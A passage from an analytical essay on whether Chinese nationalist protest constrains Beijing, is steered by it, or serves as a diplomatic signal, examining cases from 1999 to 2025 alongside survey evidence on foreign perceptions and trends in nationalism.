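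Harsh rhetoric is easier to use than military force, and the evidence on whether Beijing uses it to distract people from problems at home is more mixed. Erin Baggott Carter has argued that Beijing becomes more hostile towards the United States when economic conditions at home worsen. But official media have carried far less foreign news under Xi than under his predecessors, which would be surprising if he regularly used foreign quarrels as a distraction. He may use fewer of them and choose them more carefully. Still, the instrumental view does not depend on diversion, because a government can steer anger in disputes that it did not start.

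### Why a government in control would need to calm anyone

The main objection to the instrumental view comes from Wang's own theory. If the party could steer opinion at will, the public would never be angrier than the party wanted, and pacification campaigns would be unnecessary. Each campaign is evidence that the public was angrier than the party's policy called for and that the leadership thought it dangerous to ignore that anger. Shirk could cite the same campaigns to support her view that leaders fear nationalists.

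A defender of the instrumental view can accept this and still hold that the party usually gets its way. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) finds that the state can mobilise popular nationalism behind hawkish policies when circumstances favour it, as in territorial disputes, but that blind patriotism and passive loyalty do not fully explain Chinese opinion. People have views of their own, so officials have to work to change them. They did so in 2016, and the government kept the policy it wanted. Popular anger affected Beijing's language about the ruling much more than its actions.

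The reply is less convincing when Beijing has to give something up. In June 2008 China and Japan agreed in principle to develop gas fields in the East China Sea together. Chinese internet users accused the government of selling out, and officials insisted that China had conceded nothing over its sovereignty. The two governments never carried out the agreement. Public anger may not have been the cause, since Chinese energy companies and the navy had their own reasons to dislike the deal. But the deal is closer than the 2016 ruling to the kind of bargain that would test the party's control, and official reassurance was not enough to get it carried out.

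## The case that protest is a bargaining signal

In 1985 the Chinese government allowed students to march against Japan. It banned anti-Japanese marches in 1990 and 1996, when lighthouses built by Japanese nationalists revived the dispute over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands. It allowed anti-American protests in 1999 and prevented them in 2001. According to Weiss's dissertation, the government allowed them again in 2003, the year the Iraq war began.

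The strength of public feeling does not explain this record. The party's patriotic education campaign began between the 1985 march and the 1996 ban, so students probably disliked Japan at least as much in 1996 as in 1985. Weiss spent 12 months on fieldwork in China, Hong Kong and Japan and interviewed more than 100 officials, activists and experts. She concluded that leaders weigh the domestic risks of a protest against how much it could help them in a negotiation.

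### Tied hands and accepted risks

A protest can tie the government's hands in a negotiation by making a later concession more damaging. It can also show that the government cares enough about the dispute to risk unrest. The political scientist James Fearon drew a similar distinction in 1997 between signals that tie a leader's hands and signals that impose a loss on the leader whatever happens next. Weiss's theory uses both mechanisms, which fail under different conditions.

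To illustrate the first mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that standing firm in a dispute leaves Beijing 5 points worse off, through lost trade and the danger of a clash.

| | Streets quiet | Crowds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of conceding** | 2 | 8 |
| **Cost of standing firm** | 5 | 5 |
| **Cheaper choice** | Concede | Stand firm |

When there are no protests, Beijing would rather concede, and a foreign government that knows this will wait for it to do so. Once protesters are in the streets, conceding would look like surrender and hurt Beijing more than standing firm, so Beijing will stand firm. The foreign government must then give way or accept a long dispute.

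But if the foreign government refuses to give way, Beijing loses 5, when it could have settled quietly and lost only 2. If Beijing loses nothing when the foreign government concedes, allowing the protest makes sense only when the chance of a concession is above 60 per cent. At exactly 60 per cent, Beijing has a 40 per cent chance of losing 5, which is an average loss of 2, the same as settling quietly.

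Hand-tying fails when the crowd does not make conceding damaging enough to Beijing. If the damage were 4 instead of 8, Beijing would still prefer to concede. The damage could be that low if the police can easily clear the streets before a deal, or if newspapers can present the deal as a victory. The crowd also changes nothing if Beijing would have stood firm without it.

In the second mechanism, allowing a protest shows how much Beijing values winning a dispute, even if the crowd does not make conceding any more damaging. Suppose a protest has a 10 per cent chance of turning into unrest that does the government 40 units of damage, an expected loss of 4. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the government wins the dispute if it allows the protest and loses if it bans it. A government that values winning at 6 will allow the protest, since it comes out 2 ahead on average, but one that values winning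 at 3 will not. Foreign officials cannot see how much Beijing values winning, but they can see the crowd and infer that the value is above 4.

This inference depends on how dangerous the protest is. If good policing cuts the chance of unrest to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.8 and both governments allow the protest, so foreigners learn nothing about which one they face. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, the expected loss is 8 and neither allows it.

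Weiss adds that foreign governments may fear that protests will cause instability in China or an accidental escalation, which gives them more reason to concede.

### Why a ban can reassure

*Nationalist protests, government responses, and the risk of escalation in interstate disputes* (Ciorciari and Weiss, 2016) points out that research on nationalism and diplomacy has paid much less attention to leaders who try to subdue nationalists than to leaders who pander to them. In Weiss's theory, banning protests signals reassurance, but how strongly depends on how much the ban harms the government.

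The example above left out the harm a ban does to the government. Suppose that stopping angry people from marching leaves it 2 worse off. The government that values winning at 3 will now allow the protest, because the march leaves it 1 worse off on average, which is less than the harm from a ban. Only a government that values winning at less than 2 would ban the protest.

When people are very angry, a march is weaker evidence of the government's resolve, because the government may have allowed it only out of fear of stopping it. A ban is then stronger evidence that the government wants to settle. Banning a protest that few people wanted to join carries almost no political risk, so it should reassure nobody.

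Officials can stop a protest most easily before anyone has gathered, when they need only warn a few organisers and lock some campus gates. After several days, they may have to use force on people who are shouting the government's own slogans. If Beijing intends to compromise, it should therefore act early. If it waits, foreign governments may reasonably conclude that it either wanted the protest or could not stop it.

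### Belgrade and Hainan

Weiss's main test compares the embassy bombing of 1999 with the EP-3 collision of 2001. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called it a mistake caused by faulty maps, but few people in China believed that explanation. Crowds threw stones and paint at the American embassy in Beijing and kept the ambassador, James Sasser, inside for days. In Chengdu, protesters set fire to the American consul's residence.

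Hu Jintao, then vice-president, went on television to support lawful protest and warn against excesses. State media did not report President Clinton's apology until 11 May, three days after the bombing, when the protests were winding down. The government evidently chose to let them continue for a while, despite the risk of doing so less than a month before the tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown.

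Weiss argues that the way Beijing handled the crowds affected what American officials believed about its resolve. Clinton apologised several times and sent a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, to Beijing in June to explain the error. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building.

It is hard to say how much of this the protests achieved. The United States had bombed a Chinese embassy, and it would surely have apologised and paid something even if no one in China had marched. American officials also had reason to doubt that the crowds were a sign of resolve. If Shirk is right that the party bused students to the American embassy to protect itself, the crowds were mainly a sign that the leaders were afraid.

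Weiss can accept much of Shirk's reading, since leaders who fear the crowd will also find it harder to concede. But in this case Beijing was free to compromise again within six months. The protests ended within days, and in November Beijing and Washington agreed on the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization, although American apologies and money had made agreement easier and trade was a separate matter from the bombing.

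In 2001 China held the 24 American crew members of an EP-3 plane for 11 days. Washington then sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the plane's landing without verbal clearance. The Chinese government told its public that the letter was an apology, which the American government denied at home. Weiss told The Diplomat that China's ban on student marches had helped reassure the Bush administration.

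Her evidence is better here because she cites an account that John Keefe, an embassy official, published the same year. At least one American close to the negotiations therefore noticed the ban and connected it with Beijing's wish to keep the incident small. The ban may not have changed any decision in Washington, though. Beijing was also telling the Americans directly that it wanted to contain the crisis, and the Bush administration would have wanted its crew back in any case.

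The two crises also differ in too many ways for the protests to explain the different outcomes. In 1999 the Americans admitted fault, whereas in 2001 each government blamed the other's pilot, and China held the American crew and plane, which gave it enough leverage without protests. The comparison supports the claim that Beijing's treatment of protest matched its diplomatic aims, but it is weaker evidence that this treatment changed what the Americans did.

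### Disputes without crowds

ChinaFile notes that Beijing has never allowed street protests over Taiwan, the issue Chinese nationalists care about most. This seems to be a problem for the theory that protest shows resolve, because one would expect Beijing to allow protests where it most wants to convince foreigners of its resolve.

Beijing prevented protests when Chen Shui-bian, whose party favoured independence, won Taiwan's presidency in 2000, and again when he won a second term in 2004. In her interview with The Diplomat, Weiss attributes this to the risk that crowds would alienate Taiwanese voters and force the government into military action. Beijing had already concluded that its military threats in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 were counterproductive.

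The numerical example gives the same result. Tying one's hands makes sense only when the other side is likely to concede, and a crowd in Beijing could make Taiwanese voters less likely to do so. It makes even less sense if standing firm means war. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that democratic leaders usually avoid threats that would commit them because they prefer to keep their options open. Chinese leaders seem to share this preference where the stakes are highest.

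Weiss gives another reason for the lack of street protests in China in May 2014. China had moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claimed, and rioters in Vietnam killed several Chinese workers. Chinese media played down the riots and stressed that Vietnam was arresting the "troublemakers". Weiss suspects that the Chinese authorities shut down calls for protest because China already controlled the nearby Paracel Islands and didn't need to show more resolve. Marches might also have led to more attacks on Chinese citizens in Vietnam.

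Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the absence of protest harder to interpret. It may mean that Beijing wants a compromise, as in 2001, that a protest would be too dangerous, or that Beijing is already winning. A foreign government that expected a compromise because of the calm in May 2014 would have been wrong, since the rig stayed where it was until July.

### What foreigners infer from Chinese anger

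Andrew Chubb, a political scientist at Lancaster University, has tested how people outside China interpret these signals. In 2022 he presented people in 11 countries and territories around China with an imaginary crisis. In most versions, a Chinese government ship and one from the respondent's country collide in disputed waters and several people die. Chinese forces demand to arrest the other side's commander. Both governments keep the standoff secret, and China privately threatens economic punishment and, if necessary, force.

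Respondents estimated how likely China was to use force, impose serious economic punishment or eventually back down. They then learned that Beijing had made the crisis public. Each respondent read about either mass street protests, a threatening official statement or a wave of online calls for war, and answered again.

The Asia Society report on this experiment, based on 10,852 responses, found that 43 per cent raised their estimate of China's resolve and 39 per cent lowered it. The split depended partly on the action in question. Publicity generally made people more confident that China would punish their country economically and refuse to back down, but more people lowered than raised their estimate of the chance that it would use force. Chubb suggests that some saw China as a "cautious bully" that would rather use force when its own public was not watching.

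The result for street protest partly supports Weiss. Respondents generally took protest as a credible sign that China would not back down. But of the three kinds of news, it did least to convince them that China would escalate. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seem to have treated it as a safety valve that made force less likely, and only Singaporeans tended to see it as a sign of escalation. This does not refute Weiss's theory, which is mainly about whether a government will give way, but protest evidently does not make every threat more believable.

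The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the theory. Every respondent received news between the two rounds of questions, so there is no way to tell how much people would have changed their answers without it. This matters because the shifts were almost evenly split, with 43 per cent moving one way and 39 per cent the other. Respondents were also ordinary citizens, who do not usually decide how to answer a Chinese demand.

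Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, deals with the second problem by surveying 799 experts in nine countries and territories, including the United States, Japan and Taiwan. The sample included analysts, former officials and policy advisers. The experts took Chinese public opinion much more seriously than ordinary citizens had. After Beijing went public, they rated China as substantially more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down.

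American experts were at first the most confident that China would back down. They and the British and Australian experts were also more likely to raise their estimates afterwards than experts in the other six places. This is decent evidence that public anger in China can change foreign assessments. But the headline figures combine official threats, online outrage and street demonstrations, so they do not show that experts reacted to the risk of unrest that Weiss emphasises.

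Neither survey suggests that Beijing would gain much by being believed. Among the public, 60 to 65 per cent did not change their views about what their own government should do. Nearly 20 per cent became more favourable to sending military reinforcements, only slightly more than the 17 per cent who became less favourable. Experts also moved more towards a military response and standing firm than towards compromise.

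There were exceptions. Respondents in Japan and the Philippines became somewhat more willing to seek a compromise. After Beijing went public, Australians and Vietnamese both thought China was less likely to use force, but Australians became more supportive of a military response and Vietnamese less supportive. People who draw the same conclusion about China may still want different policies.

The public survey also suggests that people with colder feelings towards China tend to see it as more resolved. In *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,051 people's answers from the secret stage of the crisis, before any mention of protests or online anger. On average, respondents put the chance that China would use force at 64 per cent and the chance that it would back down at 47 per cent. Those with cold feelings towards China gave it a 41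 per cent chance of backing down, compared with 55 per cent among those with warm feelings.

The data do not establish whether disliking China makes people see it as resolved or seeing it as resolved makes them dislike it. In either case, the people most convinced of China's resolve are often those least inclined to accommodate it. Chubb and colleagues conclude that a state that appears resolved may harden opposition to compromise in the country it is trying to influence. In the numerical example, that would lower the chance of a foreign concession, perhaps below the 60 per cent needed to make tying one's hands worthwhile.

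Chinese leaders may understand this. In 2017, when Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project near Bhutan, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements. After a deadly border clash with India in 2020, Beijing tried to limit what the Chinese public knew. The Asia Society report says it did so because it recognized how strong nationalist feeling was in India.

### Staged anger

The most common objection to Weiss's theory is that foreign governments know the Communist Party manages protests, and so will discount them. Someone who sees officials bus students to an embassy and home again will not think the government is in much danger.

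Weiss accepts that officials manage the protests but says they often do so to stop protesters from getting out of control or straying off-message. If so, careful management is a sign that officials see a danger. But successful management also reduces the danger, which makes the signal less valuable. In the example, a 10 per cent risk separated the more resolved government from the less resolved one, and a 2 per cent risk did not. Beijing would like a protest that looks dangerous to foreigners but is safe for itself. Experienced foreign officials, however, will learn to tell such a protest from a dangerous one.

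In 2014, Weiss told The Diplomat that selective tolerance of protest had bred cynicism at home and abroad. Her remedy was more open debate. If Chinese liberals could safely disagree with nationalists about foreign policy, foreigners would have more reason to believe both groups when they took the same side over a disputed island. Censorship hides disagreement, so foreigners learn little from apparent agreement. Xi has instead tightened control of public discussion, which has presumably made Chinese anger less persuasive abroad.

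### From streets to screens

Weiss's reasoning applies much less well to online nationalism because posts are easy to delete. If the chance that online anger leads to serious unrest were 0.5 per cent, the expected loss in the earlier example would be 0.2, and almost any government would tolerate that risk. Online anger might still make it slightly harder for Beijing to back down, but censors can undo much of that effect too.

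The Chinese authorities themselves seem to distinguish speech from assembly. In a 2013 study of censorship, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people organise. Similarly, according to Weiss, a 2010 petition against American arms sales to Taiwan disappeared shortly after internet users called for street protests. Foreign officials would therefore learn more from whether calls to gather stay online than from the number of angry posts. Weiss also argues that social media has made street protest harder to suppress, so tolerating such calls is risky.

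Foreign publics do not distinguish between online outrage and street protest as sharply as the theory suggests they should. In Chubb's 2022 experiment, online calls for war did more than official threats to convince people that China would use force. Online outrage also did more than street protest to convince them that economic punishment was coming, perhaps because consumer boycotts usually begin online. Vietnamese respondents were an exception. They were sceptical, perhaps because they also live under a Leninist party.

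Two disputes give mixed evidence. In May 2012, during a standoff over Scarborough Shoal, threatening editorials set off a wave of online demands for war with the Philippines. Manila soon returned to the negotiating table, and China ended up in control of the shoal. But China also had more ships nearby and had begun holding up imports of Philippine bananas, so the online anger may have contributed little. In the dispute near Bhutan in 2017, Chinese propaganda warned India that "the public's patience is running short". After 72 days both sides pulled back and China stopped building the road, so if the warnings constrained Beijing at all, they did not prevent it from compromising.

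Beijing has not allowed anti-foreign marches as large as those of 2012 since then. By Weiss's original reasoning, foreign governments might find their absence reassuring. Yet there were no mass marches in August 2022 either, when China responded to Nancy Pelosi's visit by firing ballistic missiles into the sea around Taiwan. Taiwan was always an exception to the pattern, but if Xi now bans marches in every dispute, foreign governments can no longer tell from a ban which disputes he wants to settle.

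## Whether protest changed policy: the anti-Japanese marches of 2005 and 2012

The anti-Japanese marches of 2005 and 2012 are the best cases for checking whether protest changed Beijing's policy, because who acted first is fairly well documented. If the marches changed policy, Beijing should have done something afterward that it was not already inclined to do.

### 2005: the Security Council seat

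In early 2005 Japan was campaigning with Brazil, Germany and India for permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Activists inside and outside China started an online petition against Japan's bid, and tens of millions of people signed it. Weiss (2013), in *Hearing on “China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas”*, notes that China's main web portals soon carried the petition, which suggested the state approved. On 5 April Japan's education ministry increased tensions by approving a history textbook that critics accused of glossing over wartime atrocities.

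By then the protests had already begun. A crowd attacked a Japanese-owned supermarket in Chengdu on 2 April. A week later at least 10,000 people marched in Beijing, and some of them threw stones at the Japanese embassy. On 16 April tens of thousands marched in Shanghai and broke windows at the Japanese consulate. Police in the major cities knew the protests were planned and did not try to stop them. They told Japanese diplomats to move their cars, instructed well-known activists to stay at home and guided marchers along set routes.

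On 19 April the foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, told 3,500 officials in Beijing that people should not join unauthorised marches. Two days later the Ministry of Public Security said that marches organised online or by text message were illegal without police approval. At a summit in Indonesia on 22 April, Koizumi apologised for Japan's wartime conduct, and Hu Jintao met him the next day. Police then prevented marches rumoured for the May holiday, and the government sent former diplomats to universities to explain why relations with Japan mattered. The wave had lasted about three weeks.

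Beijing had never wanted Japan to have a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and RANE's *China Looks to Contain Nationalist Protests* (2012) gives this as one reason the government largely tolerated the marches. In September 2004 a Foreign Ministry spokesman had already dismissed the argument that Japan's large payments to the UN earned it a seat. China could have blocked the bid without the marches, since any change to the council's permanent membership requires its ratification, but they gave it a more respectable reason to object than not wanting a rival on the council. Wen Jiabao said on 12 April 2005 that the protests should make Japan reflect on its history.

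The public may still have pushed Beijing further than it meant to go. Weiss argues that the marches would have been far harder to stop if the government had not toughened its opposition to Japan's Security Council bid and then claimed success. But Beijing only moved from a veiled objection to an open one, which is a small change in policy. Washington also opposed the four countries' joint plan, and African governments wanted a different one, so the plan never reached a vote. Beijing did not soften after the marches ended. On 23 May, more than a month after the Shanghai march, Vice-Premier Wu Yi cancelled a meeting with Koizumi hours before it was due to start.

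### Reilly's account of tolerance and persuasion

The political scientist James Reilly explains such episodes in general terms in a book on China's relations with Japan from 1980 to 2010. ChinaFile's *Strong Society, Smart State*, a summary of the book, describes the Chinese government as answering public anger with "tolerance, responsiveness, persuasion, and repression". In Reilly's account, a wave of protest builds when a provocation from Japan coincides with sensational news coverage and active campaigners. Leaders who disagree are slow to suppress it. They let people vent for a while and respond with harsher language, postponed talks or sometimes a changed decision. Then they restrain the organisers and use propaganda to bring public opinion back towards their preferred policy.

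Reilly puts more weight on public pressure than Weiss does. Weiss thinks officials allowed the marches partly for their diplomatic value, and the police preparations of 2005 fit her view somewhat better. Officials warned diplomats to move their cars, so they had time to decide whether the march should go ahead.

The aftermath of the 2005 protests fits Reilly's account well. When Shinzo Abe and then Yasuo Fukuda dealt with Chinese leaders in 2006 and 2007, the Chinese authorities kept activists under surveillance, censored nationalist forums, and closed an online petition for a national holiday named after the disputed islands. Weiss would call these measures reassurance. Relations recovered, and the protests had little visible effect on policy.

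It is harder to show that the protests changed any major decision. According to OverDrive's description of the book, the protests of the early 2000s impeded negotiations and interrupted economic cooperation. Some of the interruptions were short, though. Activists petitioned against Japanese high-speed rail technology in 2003, but the railway ministry ordered trains from a Kawasaki-led group the following year.

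Reilly's claim about divided leaders also fits the 1980s, when reformers and conservatives openly disagreed about Japan, better than it fits 2005. Beijing knew that Koizumi's term as party leader would end in September 2006, so it would have behaved much the same whether it was content to wait for his successor or public pressure kept it from dealing with him.

### Quiet streets and a hard policy in 2010

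The Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands were a relatively peripheral issue between China and Japan until 2010, according to *More Significance than Value* (2019). On 7 September that year, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the islands, and Japan arrested the captain. Nationalists called for large marches on 18 September, the anniversary of Japan's 1931 invasion of Manchuria. The authorities allowed only small demonstrations. Police invited activists to "drink tea", a euphemism for questioning, and a web forum where people were planning marches went offline.

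Japan extended the captain's detention the next day. China then postponed talks on gas fields, reportedly stopped exporting rare earths (metals that Japanese manufacturers needed) and arrested four Japanese employees of a construction company. Japan released the captain on 24 September. Sizeable marches took place in about two dozen Chinese cities only after Beijing had got what it wanted, between 16 and 26 October.

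So Beijing took its harshest measures while keeping people off the streets. It may still have worried about opinion online, but it did not need street protests to make it act. Japanese officials had noticed the restraint on protest, and Weiss suggests that it inadvertently led them to underestimate how strongly China would react two years later.

### 2012: the island purchase

The chronology in Zhang (2022), in *The construction of nationalism in Chinese media events in the reform era*, together with Weiss's and Chubb's accounts, gives this order of events:

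| Date in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Shintaro Ishihara, Tokyo's right-wing governor, proposes that the city buy three of the islands from their private owner |
| 7 July | Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda announces that the national government plans to buy them |
| 15 August | Activists from Hong Kong land on the islands; Japan detains 14 and frees them two days later |
| 18–19 August | Protests take place in about 40 Chinese cities |
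| 10 September | Japan decides to go ahead; China publishes the lines from which it measures territorial waters around the islands |
| 11 September | Japan signs the contract, and Chinese web searches for the islands peak |
| 14 September | Chinese patrol ships enter the waters within 12 nautical miles of the islands |
| 15–16 September | Mass rallies turn violent in many cities |
| 18 September | People demonstrate in more than 125 cities |
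| 19 September | The demonstrations end |

Beijing wanted Japan to drop its plan to buy the islands, and it seems to have encouraged the August protests for that reason. Hong Kong or mainland authorities normally stop activists from reaching the islands. Chubb (2021), in *Chinese Nationalism and the “Gray Zone”*, notes that this time they let the activists' boat through, and central state media covered the voyage live. Hu Jintao also warned Noda in person on 9 September, but Tokyo bought the islands anyway. Noda later admitted that he had expected some reaction but not one on this scale.

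Over the next few days the main evening news on state television ran long features on the dispute. On 14 September it put them ahead of the activities of party leaders, which is very unusual. In Beijing, police closed the road outside the Japanese embassy to traffic so that people could protest in a controlled space. Police had less control elsewhere, and rioters set fire to a Panasonic factory in Qingdao and destroyed a Toyota dealership.

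Some protesters attacked government offices or demanded unpaid wages. Many carried portraits of Mao, which observers took as possible support for Bo Xilai, a popular regional leader whom the party had purged that spring. The party was weeks away from a congress that would choose its next leaders, so it was a bad time for crowds to take sides. On 18 September the Central Propaganda Department told the media to play down stories about China's retaliation. The next day police in Beijing reopened the embassy road and sent text messages telling people not to protest there again.

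### Whether the crowds sent the ships

The most important change in policy was at sea. Before September 2012, Japan alone administered the waters around the islands. Since then, Chinese government ships have regularly patrolled those waters.

Gries, Steiger and Wang (2016), in *Popular Nationalism and China's Japan Policy*, argue that public opinion helped to harden Chinese policy. They examined anti-Japanese talk and action online and in Chinese cities, and found that anger flared up before policy hardened. They accept that secrecy among top leaders prevents a definitive answer, but call the circumstantial evidence "compelling". Pacific Forum's *China's Self-Absorbed Nationalism*, written just after the August marches, likewise says that the marches pressured officials to be firm.

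The dates partly support this argument. Web searches peaked three days before the patrols began, so the leaders knew the public was watching. But Chubb has good evidence that officials wanted the patrols before the public was angry. Central media had raised the idea of regular patrols in March, a month before Ishihara's proposal. Chinese government ships first entered the 12-mile zone in 2008 and entered it three times in the year before the crisis. The patrols also needed survey data and ships from all three of China's regional fleets, which would have been hard to arrange in the four days after the purchase. The worst riots also came after the ships had arrived.

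Gries and colleagues could reply that public anger may have persuaded the leaders to use a plan they already had, but the purchase alone would probably have been enough to persuade them. Fravel (2021), in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, argues that China escalated because Japan's actions challenged its relatively weak position in the dispute. Japan controlled the islands and had now strengthened its legal title. If China had done nothing, its position would have weakened further, whatever the public thought.

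Chubb thinks public anger affected Beijing's diplomacy. China cancelled celebrations of the 40th anniversary of relations with Japan and stayed away from a World Bank meeting in Tokyo, and he believes its leaders would have preferred to do neither. This is plausible, though governments often cancel meetings to show displeasure. He also counts China's submission of its territorial-sea lines to the UN as a response to public opinion. That example is weaker, because the lines defined the zone Chinese ships were about to patrol.

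In his account, Beijing raised public expectations by encouraging the first protests in August, so when its warning failed in September, it faced humiliation in front of a public it had mobilized itself. Tying one's hands in this way is supposed to make the other side give way, but Tokyo did not. Noda could not easily back down, because he was buying the islands largely to keep them away from Ishihara.

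Chubb suggests that the September protests were more useful to Beijing, because Japan's coast guard had reason to fear that obstructing the patrols would set off something worse. He infers this mainly from the timing, and Tokyo had other reasons to avoid a collision.

### Which cities marched

In *The Political Geography of Nationalist Protest in China*, Wallace and Weiss (2015) found that local conditions helped predict where protests occurred. We would expect little such connection if Beijing had simply ordered the protests. More than a quarter of the 287 cities they examined had no protest. Protest was more likely where the state had promoted patriotism more heavily and where there were many students and migrants, who tend to have time to march and fewer family ties to hold them back.

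Protest was less likely in cities with more unemployed graduates or larger ethnic minority populations. Wallace and Weiss think local officials in these cities feared that a march would turn into a protest about something else, though these groups may have been less interested in the islands. Cities with well-established leaders saw more protest, perhaps because those leaders were more confident of containing it. The central government made protest possible in 2012, and local residents and officials then strongly influenced whether it happened.

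The mixture matters for the instrumental view because propaganda needs a receptive audience. The Asan Forum's *Scenario of China's Fault II* cites Shogo Suzuki's argument that the party's emphasis on Japanese imperialism is influential only because many people already feel strongly about it. Not all commercial media encouraged that feeling. Zhang studied 18 commentaries on the dispute published by Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, and found that they were mostly aimed at cooling nationalism. She concludes that this helped to prevent serious action offline, but that is hard to accept because crowds burned a factory that month.

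Local officials had good reason to be nervous about spontaneous protests. Foley, Wallace and Weiss (2018), in *The Political and Economic Consequences of Nationalist Protest in China*, found that party leaders in cities with relatively spontaneous protests were less likely to win promotion. Even if the party thought these protests helped its diplomacy, it did not reward the officials who had allowed them.

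### When Beijing escalates

Two waves of protest against one country are a small sample, but Chubb's full study covers nine cases or groups of cases in which China used its coast guard or similar forces to press maritime claims. He thinks popular nationalism plausibly contributed to only three: fishing disputes with Indonesia, the Scarborough Shoal standoff and the island crisis of 2012. Even in those, he doubts that China would have acted differently without it.

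Some of the other cases are close to decisive evidence that leaders were not trying to satisfy the public, because the public did not know about the incidents or was paying little attention. One is the ramming of Vietnamese vessels that had puzzled Shirk. The Chinese public learned of a serious 2007 clash near the Paracel Islands only six years later, from a television documentary. Another is Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese ships began a constant watch on a Philippine outpost in May 2013, when web searches for "South China Sea" were at their lowest in two years.

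But Chubb selected cases in which China was assertive. They are a good test of whether nationalism causes assertiveness, but not of whether it prevents compromise. Testing that would require cases where Beijing considered a concession and abandoned it.

Weijun Xu's 2025 book on China's bilateral disputes from 1992 to 2022 also covers softer responses. Xu argues that Beijing's toughness depended on how important it considered the relationship, how highly it ranked the interests at stake and how severe it thought the dispute had become. He concludes that popular nationalism had limited influence. But all three factors are the leaders' perceptions, and a researcher who infers them from the policy will always find that they explain it.

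Chenchao Lian, a doctoral student at Oxford, attributes more influence to public anger. He argues in Asia Times that Beijing escalates when it thinks nationalist feeling threatens stability at home, as in 1999, 2012 and 2022. Otherwise, he says, it usually protects valuable economic ties, as it did in 2001 and in 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Lian's best example is the arrest of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the technology company Huawei, in Canada in December 2018. The United States had requested the arrest, so Chinese nationalists had at least as much reason to be angry with Washington as with Ottawa. But Beijing punished Canada, detaining two Canadians and restricting trade, and was relatively restrained towards the United States. He attributes this to the greater value of China's relationship with the United States. Canada was also holding Meng, which made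 it the obvious country to press. On either explanation, Beijing chose its target according to its interests.

### Since 2012

Several of China's disputes since 2012 could have produced marches on the same scale, but none did. After the South China Sea ruling of 2016, nearly all the anger stayed online. In 2017 small groups protested outside shops owned by Lotte, a South Korean company that had provided land for the THAAD missile system. In 2023, when Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, people in China made abusive phone calls to Japanese businesses. The dispute with Japan in 2025 brought no mass marches either.

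Beijing took a hard line in most of these disputes without people in the streets, which is further evidence that it does not need marches to push it into one. The experience of 2012 probably made marches less attractive to officials, because those marches had failed to stop the purchase and had given people with other grievances a chance to gather. But preventing a march is easier than ending one, and since 2012 the authorities have not had to end a nationwide wave of anti-foreign protest. We therefore cannot tell from their success in keeping people at home how they would cope if Japanese forces killed a Chinese sailor. Gries and colleagues predict that the pressure for war would then be more than the leaders could manage.

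### How the three views fared

The constraint view predicts that protest pushes leaders into a harder line than they want. If this happened at all, it was in the sharper opposition to Japan's UN bid in 2005 and the cancelled meetings of 2012. On the larger matters, the leaders already opposed the bid itself and wanted the patrols.

If the party steers the anger, state media should lead the public and officials should be able to end protests when they choose. State media led in August 2012, and officials ended both waves, but it took them three weeks in 2005, and in 2012 they acted only after serious violence. This view also doesn't easily explain why local officials seem to have suffered for protests that served the central leadership.

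Weiss's theory correctly predicted that Beijing would allow marches when it wanted to look firm and stifle them when it wanted to repair relations. The marches of October 2010 fit less well, since they came after Japan had released the captain. Her theory also predicts that permitted protests will make foreign governments more cautious, but the August protests did not dissuade Noda from the purchase, and it is hard to say how much the 2005 marches contributed to the failure of Japan's bid.

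Beijing did not want to make a concession in 2005 or 2012, so neither wave of marches tested whether a crowd could stop it from making one. The nearest case is the unfulfilled 2008 agreement with Japan on gas fields. Street crowds did not stop that agreement, since police kept the protest outside the Japanese embassy to about a dozen people. The authorities also made a nationalist website delete an open letter accusing the government of sacrificing Chinese interests.

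## Whether Chinese nationalism has been rising

China took a harder line in its maritime disputes between about 2008 and 2015. It began regular patrols around the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, took control of Scarborough Shoal and built bases on reefs in the South China Sea. Commentators often explained this by saying that the Chinese public was growing more nationalistic and that China's leaders had to keep up. That explanation must be wrong if nationalism stayed level or fell during those years.

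Rising nationalism would not prove the explanation right, because the leaders' own propaganda might have caused it. If the public had always been fiercely nationalistic, that could also make compromise difficult, but it could not explain why policy became tougher when it did.

### Johnston's Beijing survey

The best evidence on the trend comes from the Beijing Area Study, a repeated survey of the city's residents by researchers at Peking University. *Is Chinese Nationalism Rising?* (Johnston 2016) uses its results from 1998 to 2015. Each round questioned a new sample drawn from across the city, so Johnston could compare answers from similar samples over time instead of counting protests or angry posts.

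From 2002 the survey asked people how far they agreed with three statements about China. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* reports how the share who strongly agreed had changed by 2015:

| Statement | Strong agreement, 2002 to 2015 |
|---|---|
| I would rather be a citizen of China than of any other country | Fell sharply |
| China is generally a better country than most others | Rose slightly |
| People should support their government even when it is wrong | Fell sharply |

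On the two statements where strong agreement fell, more people agreed "somewhat". Beijing's residents had therefore become less fervent, which does not mean they had turned against their country. Fervour probably matters more for foreign policy, since people who agree only somewhat are unlikely to join protests.

A surge in 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics, interrupted the decline. More than 70 per cent of young respondents that year preferred Chinese citizenship to any other, up from about half in 2007, and the share who thought China better than most countries doubled to more than 60 per cent. Foreign observers were just starting to describe China as newly assertive, so the surge might have contributed to the first tough decisions. But by 2015 barely a quarter of young respondents strongly agreed with the nationalist statements, a smaller share than in 2007, while China was still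 building its bases.

Young people were also less nationalistic than their elders. In every round, respondents born after 1978 were less likely to agree strongly with each of the statements. By 2015 older residents were more than twice as likely as younger ones to agree strongly that people should support the government even when it is wrong. The younger group included the first pupils to go through the patriotic education campaign of the 1990s. They might have been even less nationalistic without the campaign, but it did not make them more nationalistic than older residents.

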